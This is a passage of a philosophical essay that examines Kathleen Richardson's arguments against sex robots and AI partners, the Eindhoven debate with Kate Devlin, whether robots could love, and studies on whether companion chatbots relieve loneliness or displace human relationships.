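1. Relations between prostitutes and clients are ethically problematic, especially because clients objectify the prostitute.
2. Developers are modelling sex robots on those relations, so relations with the robots will share their faults.
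3. Relations with sex robots will therefore be ethically problematic.
4. We ought therefore to campaign against sex robots.

Danaher and colleagues think Richardson's picture of prostitution is too bleak. They cite Sanders and colleagues, who found that only a minority of clients commit violence and that regular clients and sex workers often respect each other. They also point out that people ignore the feelings of massage therapists and carpenters, yet nobody proposes to ban massage.

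Danaher and colleagues add that robot makers don't have to follow Levy's model. The makers of Roxxxy, an early sex robot, advertised a personality called "Frigid Farah" that showed reluctance when its owner made advances. A regulator could forbid that setting and require robots to signal consent, without banning the robots. Studies of pornography and sexual violence have produced conflicting results, and Danaher and colleagues think it is too early to say whether sex robots would encourage or reduce aggression toward other people. They want any harm weighed against the benefits, such as pleasure, or sexual experience for people whose disabilities have kept them from it.

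Critics object most strongly to the step from identifying a problem to starting a campaign. Richardson had modelled her campaign on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Anders Sandberg had already objected to this in *Sex and death among the robots*, a 2015 post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre. He argued that banning killer robots directly prevents killings, while banning sex robots is a roundabout way of getting people to be nicer to each other, and that other measures might work much better.

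In *Are Sex Robots as Bad as Killer Robots?*, a talk abstract, Richardson responded by asking how gender politics shapes which technologies a male-dominated field finds ethically problematic. The question is fair, but answering it wouldn't show that sex robots do harm. What she told Murphy is a better reply to Sandberg. If the sex trade is the source of the problem, she can agree with him that banning robots is the wrong measure and say that she is attacking the sex trade itself.

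This makes her campaign's name slightly misleading. It also requires her to defend abolishing the sex trade, which Danaher and colleagues argue against too. They argue that someone who sells sex because they are short of money will still be short of money after a ban, and will either lose that option or have to sell sex in more dangerous conditions.

### The Eindhoven debate

Kate Devlin, who works on artificial intelligence at King's College London, favours redesigning sex robots. In Goldsmiths' *In defence of sex machines* (2015), she shared some of Richardson's misgivings about Levy's model but opposed a ban. The two debated online on 31 May 2021. Studium Generale Eindhoven's *Sex, Robots and Artificial Intimacy* (2021) announced the debate as a choice between seeing sex robots as a "physical and moral threat" and seeing them as a logical next step in evolution.

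*Is it time to have sex with robots?*, a preview in the university's magazine, Cursor, called their views "utterly opposing". It quoted Devlin as saying that nothing stops people from having sex with an object that doesn't look, feel or move like a person. But Richardson doesn't object to vibrators. She told Murphy that she was concerned about the idea of entering into a relationship with an object, not about what people rub on their genitals. Both might accept a machine that looked nothing like a woman and that nobody called a girlfriend.

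Richardson's best reply to Devlin is that companies keep making robots that look like women instead of the kind Devlin favours. Ennis complains that straight men decide what the industry builds, and she says that RealDoll's parent company wanted a woman in charge to bring in other perspectives. But the company's new robot is still a talking doll, which Ennis calls "she".

The moderator, Lily Frank, planned to ask about people whose disabilities or traumatic experiences make sex difficult. Richardson had said in 2020 that people should deal with relationship problems "with other people". This is good advice for people who have others to turn to, but Devlin's approach offers more to those who don't, though a machine could give them pleasure without being their partner. Frank doubted that a machine could be a partner, and in Innovation Origins' *New sex technologies raise many questions* (2021)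 she asked whether a robot could ever really choose someone or sacrifice anything for them.

### Could a robot love its owner?

Frank had already worked on this question with the philosopher Sven Nyholm. In *From Sex Robots to Love Robots*, Nyholm and Frank (2017) conclude that mutual love between humans and robots is possible in principle but hard to achieve. They draw up a "job description" for a robot that could take part in mutual love, based on three ideas about love: that lovers are a good match, value each other as particular individuals, and are steadfastly committed to each other.

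RealDoll's robot would not qualify as a partner. It may suit its owner very well, but he could do nothing to suit it in return. It can store his birthday and his opinions, but it would presumably store the next owner's in the same way. It will stay with him, but this doesn't show commitment because it is unable to leave.

Nyholm and Frank can accept all this and still reject Richardson's stronger claim. According to Caon, she argues that sex robots can never take part in I-you relations because of the property logic behind them. This repeats the argument from origins, which is no more convincing for sex robots than it was for Pepper.

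Richardson has a better argument available: either the robot cannot love, and the relationship is one-sided, or it can, and nobody should be able to buy it. Danaher and colleagues point out that if a sex robot were a moral agent, its consent would become a serious issue. A robot that could love its owner could presumably also refuse him, and a company that sold it would be selling someone. A free robot, no longer a product, might still choose a human partner one day. Richardson had already linked sex robots with slavery in her 2016 article *Sex Robot Matters*, where she reads the myth of Pygmalion, the sculptor whose statue comes to life, as a story of a "nonreciprocal encounter" and not of love.

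### How far the theory reaches

Caon accepts most of Richardson's case against sex robots but thinks she generalises too much about the industries behind them. Caon cites a 2017 study by Fritz and Paul that found much more female agency in queer feminist pornography than in mainstream pornography. Other research suggests that LGBTQ+ teenagers often use pornography to find information that their schools don't give them. On prostitution, Caon cites Amnesty International's position that criminalising even the buyers exposes sex workers to more violence.

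As Caon says, none of this justifies sex robots, because their makers overwhelmingly copy mainstream pornography. It is more of a problem for the manifesto, since abolishing pornography would abolish the exceptions too. Richardson could reply that the exceptions are too few to be a reason to keep the rest. That might be true, but to show it she would have to compare what people gain from the exceptions with the harm the rest of the industry does.

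Caon also suspects that the three pronouns reflect largely Western ideas about gender, property and personhood. In Richardson's defence, the book draws on accounts of love from different cultures. But adults arrange love and family life in very different ways, and evidence about infants can't show which is best.

Finally, Caon questions whether a political ethics should rest on a single model of relationship. The manifesto's call to build friendships and communities as well as families makes it broader than this might suggest. Still, a lot of decent social life involves neither attachment nor exploitation, as in Richardson's own example of the customer and the cashier. It isn't obvious where such relationships belong in a scheme whose only alternatives to attachment are treating people as property and forgetting how they differ from things.

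## AI girlfriends and chatbot companions

Very few people own a sex robot, but many talk to chatbots about their feelings. Replika, an app in which users create a character to confide in or flirt with, reports more than 40 million users, according to Otago Daily Times' *Cuddling up to the computer*. The same article cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that a third of the UK citizens it sampled had used AI for emotional support and social interaction, and that nearly one in ten did so weekly. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites an estimate that 52% of American teenagers use AI companions at least a few times a month. Chatbots have enough users for researchers to test the substitution claim in a way they could not with sex robots.

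### Richardson on AI partners

Richardson has said little publicly about particular chatbots, but her 2025 book includes AI girlfriends in its "Trojan horse" warning. A review by The Gospel Coalition, a Christian organisation, quotes her reply to people who expect such products to overcome loneliness: the trend is "to entrench human withdrawal, to produce more of what is causing ...".

On her website, Richardson blames "relational violence" between people for both "relational substitutes" and a "global attachment crisis". Many people, she says, are "opting out of relationships". She therefore describes a loop in which people withdraw from each other, their withdrawal creates a market for artificial partners, and those partners deepen the withdrawal. Evidence that lonely people take up chatbots, like evidence that doll owners are lonely, supports only the first half of this loop and doesn't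 show that artificial partners deepen the withdrawal.

Richardson gave two lectures on the subject in 2026. The title of the first, given online for a Vienna university on 31 March, ends with "technological attachment figures from robots to AI" (TU Wien, *The egocentric I, the undifferentiated we, and I-you attachment*, 2026). In attachment theory, an attachment figure is the person someone turns to for comfort when distressed, at first usually a parent. Calling a chatbot an attachment figure is a large concession, because it accepts that a machine can fill that role in a user's life. It doesn't imply that the machine gives anything back, since Harlow's infant monkeys clung to a cloth figure that did nothing for them.

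The second lecture, on 3 June, applied her three pronouns to love with robots and AI. The abstract in TU Darmstadt's *Exploring Love with Robots and AI through a Political-Ethical Pronominal Framework* (2026) includes the question of whether we are living through "a politics of dissociation or one of love". Neither lecture's abstract mentions a chatbot by name, nor does her manifesto, so readers have to infer what she would say about Replika from what she says about machines in general.

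Richardson's advice in the manifesto goes beyond machines posing as people, since she also tells readers to turn off their televisions and social media and spend more time with their attachments in person. Her one-sidedness claim doesn't support this advice, because a friend who texts from another country is taking part in the friendship. Kate Devlin, her opponent in the Eindhoven debate, defends such friendships in Byline Times' *There's a Value in What We Produce Because We Feel* (2026). Devlin grew up lonely in a small village in Northern Ireland and wishes she had been able to make friends online. Richardson would need a separate argument that relationships suffer without physical presence, and that argument would apply to pen friends as much as to chatbots.

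### A chatbot that remembers

Suppose a woman tells her Replika in March that her sister is ill, and in April it sends a message asking how the sister is. Buber wrote "My Thou affects me, as I affect it", and both halves of that sentence seem true here. She has affected the chatbot more than the care-home resident affected Pepper, because the change has lasted and shapes only what the chatbot writes to her.

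The change in the chatbot is usually modest. Typically, every user gets the same language model. The app saves details from the user's messages and adds the relevant ones to the model's input before it answers, which lets the chatbot write replies that are new and often apt. That is far more than a thermostat does, but, as with Pepper, mutuality requires more than the user and the chatbot causing changes in each other.

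Mutuality does not require memory either. A grandmother with dementia may forget within hours that her granddaughter is getting married, but she can still be delighted when she hears the news. Her granddaughter has affected her, even if she later forgets it. Unlike a chatbot, she has a moment in which the wedding matters to her. On this reading, mutuality requires someone to whom the exchange matters, so even a chatbot with perfect memory cannot provide it as long as it has no experiences. Buber might have resisted this formulation, given what he says about the tree. But Richardson needs something like it, because otherwise better memory would gradually turn chatbots into partners.

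The other half of Buber's sentence is true of chatbots, which affect their users a great deal. In February 2023, Replika's maker blocked erotic conversations, and some users grieved as if a partner had left them. After strong protests, the company gave existing users the old version back. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *She's Like a Person but Better*, recall a similar case in which OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025 and temporarily restored it after complaints. In both cases, a company changed the companion overnight and users missed the old version. The chatbot did not miss them, and only the company might have cared whether they returned.

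Most users seem to know that their chatbot isn't a person. Manoli and colleagues surveyed 204 people, about half of them Replika users and half ChatGPT users, and interviewed 30. All had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. The interviewees described deep attachments but denied that the chatbot had "real" human qualities such as sentience, a combination the researchers call "bounded personhood". Some used ChatGPT as a confidant and Replika as a writing assistant, so people didn't always use a chatbot for the purpose its label suggested.

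These were committed users who volunteered, so they can't show how common such attachments are. But they are evidence against Richardson's account of the undifferentiated we, because they accepted the companion while still distinguishing people from machines. Devlin has met people who are less clear about that distinction. They tell her "I know it's not real, but my one is real", which she says she had never heard before.

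### Short-term relief

The best evidence that chatbots help comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), a set of studies that the *Journal of Consumer Research* published in 2026. One study found signs in users' reviews that companion apps eased loneliness, but this was only a correlation, and people who gave up on an app may not have reviewed it. The experiments provide stronger evidence. In one, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than activities such as watching YouTube videos. Users also underestimated how much it would help. Another study followed people for a week and found that the companion reduced their loneliness throughout.

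De Freitas and colleagues also looked for what explained the relief, and found that it depended especially on whether the chatbot made people feel heard. Richardson would say that nobody had heard them, but she could still accept the finding, because feeling heard is a fact about the user, just as feeling tenderness towards a robot is.

Erik Hermann, a marketing professor quoted by Schoenberger, calls this the first rigorous causal evidence that AI companions can reliably provide "momentary relief from loneliness". A later experiment, described in selfctrl's newsletter *Can chatbots cure loneliness*, supports the word "momentary". Students who talked to a chatbot every day for two weeks improved in mood compared with students who kept a journal, but their loneliness fell no more than the journal-keepers' did. Loneliness fell further only among students whom the researchers had paired with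 another person.

The two results may be compatible. A conversation can make someone feel less alone that evening without changing how lonely they generally feel, and first impressions may wear off in the second week. The student experiment bears more directly on Richardson's argument because it compared the chatbot with a new human acquaintance over time and found that the acquaintance helped more.

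### Long-term displacement

The substitution claim could be true even if chatbots gave lasting relief from loneliness, because it is partly about whether people have fewer human relationships. Someone could feel less lonely because of a chatbot and so stop calling friends. A chatbot that relieves loneliness as well as a person does in the short term might be more likely to displace people than one that works badly.

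Hadero (2024), reporting for the Associated Press, describes a Stanford survey of about 1,000 students who had used Replika for over a month. A small share said the app displaced their human interactions, and roughly three times as many said it stimulated those interactions. These results are mildly encouraging, but most of the students reported neither effect, and people are not very good at judging what they would have done without an app. The survey also had no comparison group.

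A 2025 trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab is better known and easier to misread. For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT every day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The heaviest users ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, and they socialised less. Cave's company blog post, *Do AI companions help with loneliness?*, contrasts this finding with De Freitas's and concludes that the two show the "same tool, two different timescales".

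Timescale is only part of the difference. The trial was randomized, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so its finding about heavy use is only a correlation. Heavy use may have made people lonely, or people who were becoming lonelier may have used it more. The trial also couldn't show whether participants would have been better off without a chatbot, because everyone had one.

Measuring the same people repeatedly makes it a little easier to tell cause from effect. selfctrl also reports a 12-month study in which heavier use of social chatbots predicted greater emotional isolation four months later. This result fits what Richardson's loop would lead one to expect, and it comes closer than any other evidence here to supporting the loop's second half. But something else, such as a slow divorce, could have increased chatbot use first and isolation later.

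In the trial most directly relevant to displacement, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano of Princeton randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either texting a companion chatbot or playing word games. They report in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) that the chatbot had no significant overall effect on participants' social health or relationships. Those who saw more human qualities in the chatbot reported a greater effect on their dealings with family and friends, but this is again a correlation, since nobody was assigned to see it as human. People who wanted more social connection tended to see more human qualities in the chatbot.

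A trial of this size could also miss a small effect. At ten minutes a day for three weeks, it provides little evidence about people who choose a chatbot as a partner and talk to it for hours. Researchers can't realistically assign people to fall in love with one. According to openDemocracy's *The Illusion of Neutral Technology* (2026), Devlin has similarly become more sceptical of laboratory work because she thinks controlled experiments fail to capture how people really engage with technology.

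*AI Companions* (Linthicum et al., September 2026), written for Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, reviews the evidence on AI companions. It draws on outside research, including a study of more than 1,000 users of the chatbot service Character.AI, and on a one-day workshop that Stanford organised with Anthropic, with participants from OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI and elsewhere. Linthicum and colleagues found possible benefits, such as less loneliness and a chance to practise social skills, alongside dependency and isolation. They concluded that the net effect on individuals and society is still an open empirical question.

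The trials support leaving the question open, which is also convenient for the companies that took part because it gives regulators no finding to act on. Experiments support short-term relief, while the evidence for long-term displacement consists mostly of correlations among heavy users. Linthicum and colleagues ask for longer studies and for companies to share their data. They think companions should help people practice for human relationships, not replace them. Richardson would presumably reject even this use, at least if the chatbot is supposed to be a partner.

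### The case for artificial company

The psychologist Paul Bloom defends AI companions but agrees with Richardson about what they are. In *In Praise of Empathic AI* (2024), he and three co-authors proposed that AI expressions of empathy could improve human welfare, but acknowledged serious pitfalls. In a 2025 Nautilus interview, *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?*, he says of chatbots, "There's nobody home." He adds that deleting them all would make many people sad but would wrong no one.

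His best example is an 80-year-old with dementia whose family never visits. Other people find her hard to talk to because she repeats herself, but a chatbot would listen for hours. The substitution claim barely applies here, because there is no human company for the chatbot to replace. It would apply if relatives who might have visited stayed at home because she seemed happy enough with the chatbot. None of the studies above looked at families, so this remains a guess.

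Bloom identifies two losses. One is the company of a real person, which he thinks has value in itself. The other is friction, since friends disagree with us and get bored by our stories, and we improve as a result. He worries that endlessly flattering chatbots will do psychological damage, especially to the young. The people Manoli and colleagues studied liked their chatbots partly for the qualities that worry him, their constant availability and inexhaustible tolerance. His argument makes Richardson's prediction more specific. Users might keep all their friends and still become worse at friendship, which a survey that only counted friends would not detect.

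Bloom says the right question about the worst cases, including suicides after long conversations with chatbots, is whether they happen more often than after conversations with a therapist, a mother or a best friend. Devlin calls the suicides "edge cases" among many millions of users, but says nobody should dismiss them. Bloom's comparison is the right one, but nobody outside the companies can currently make it. Devlin complains that the usage data are proprietary, so researchers have to rely on discussion forums and what users report.

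Devlin sees nothing wrong with someone finding "genuine happiness" with an AI companion. She compares it to loving a fictional character or having a crush on a celebrity who doesn't know you exist. Most people regard these one-sided attachments as harmless, so the comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks one-sidedness is bad in itself. Devlin says that attachment to an AI companion becomes damaging if it harms a person's life every day.

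The comparison with Mr Darcy is less reassuring about whether chatbots could replace human relationships. In the same interview, Devlin says chatbots are new because they talk back, and very convincingly. A chatbot can ask a user about her day or suggest talking again tomorrow, which a character in a novel cannot do. A novel also ends, and its admirers often seek out other people to discuss it with. Longer studies would be needed to learn whether chatbot users do the same.

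### Design or nature?

James Muldoon and Jul Parke are much more critical of AI companions than Bloom or Devlin, but they direct their criticism mainly at the companies. In *Cruel companionship* (2025), they argue that these products turn intimacy into a commodity through emotionally manipulative design and through racialised and gendered appearances. They adapt the theorist Lauren Berlant's idea of "cruel optimism", an attachment to something that stands in the way of one's flourishing. A lonely user hopes that the chatbot will bring closeness, while the company profits from keeping the user engaged.

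Companies have made decisions about companion apps that language models did not require. Scientific American reports that users of such apps can pay around $10 to $20 a month for more control over a companion's looks, traits and voice, and that Replika charges for some relationship types, such as partner or spouse. Elon Musk's company xAI released a companion character that steered users towards sexually explicit role-play, in an app reportedly rated as suitable for twelve-year-olds in its iPhone listing.

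Richardson would agree with much of this, since charging for access to a chatbot spouse is an almost perfect example of property relations. The two accounts would differ over a chatbot that was not run for profit. Suppose a charity offered a free one that never flattered its users, ended conversations at bedtime and kept reminding them to call their relatives. Most of Muldoon and Parke's objection would no longer apply. Richardson would still say, rightly, that the chatbot was not a partner, but she would have much less reason to call it harmful. If its users still drifted away from other people, that would be evidence that the chatbot itself causes the harm, rather than the business model.

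Some of the likely problems seem to remain even if a charity owns the chatbot. It would probably still be easier to be with than a person, because it would have no bad days or needs of its own. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* considers both the goals that companies optimise for and the companion's digital nature as causes, but it offers its causal links as hypotheses for others to test.

Lawmakers have so far focused on what companies do. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have suicide-prevention protocols, clearly disclose that users are talking to an AI and give minors regular reminders, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy (2025). Disclosure addresses deception, but the users in Manoli's study became attached even though they knew they were talking to an AI. China's 2026 rules on humanlike AI services go further and treat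 emotional dependence itself as a harm that providers must guard against.
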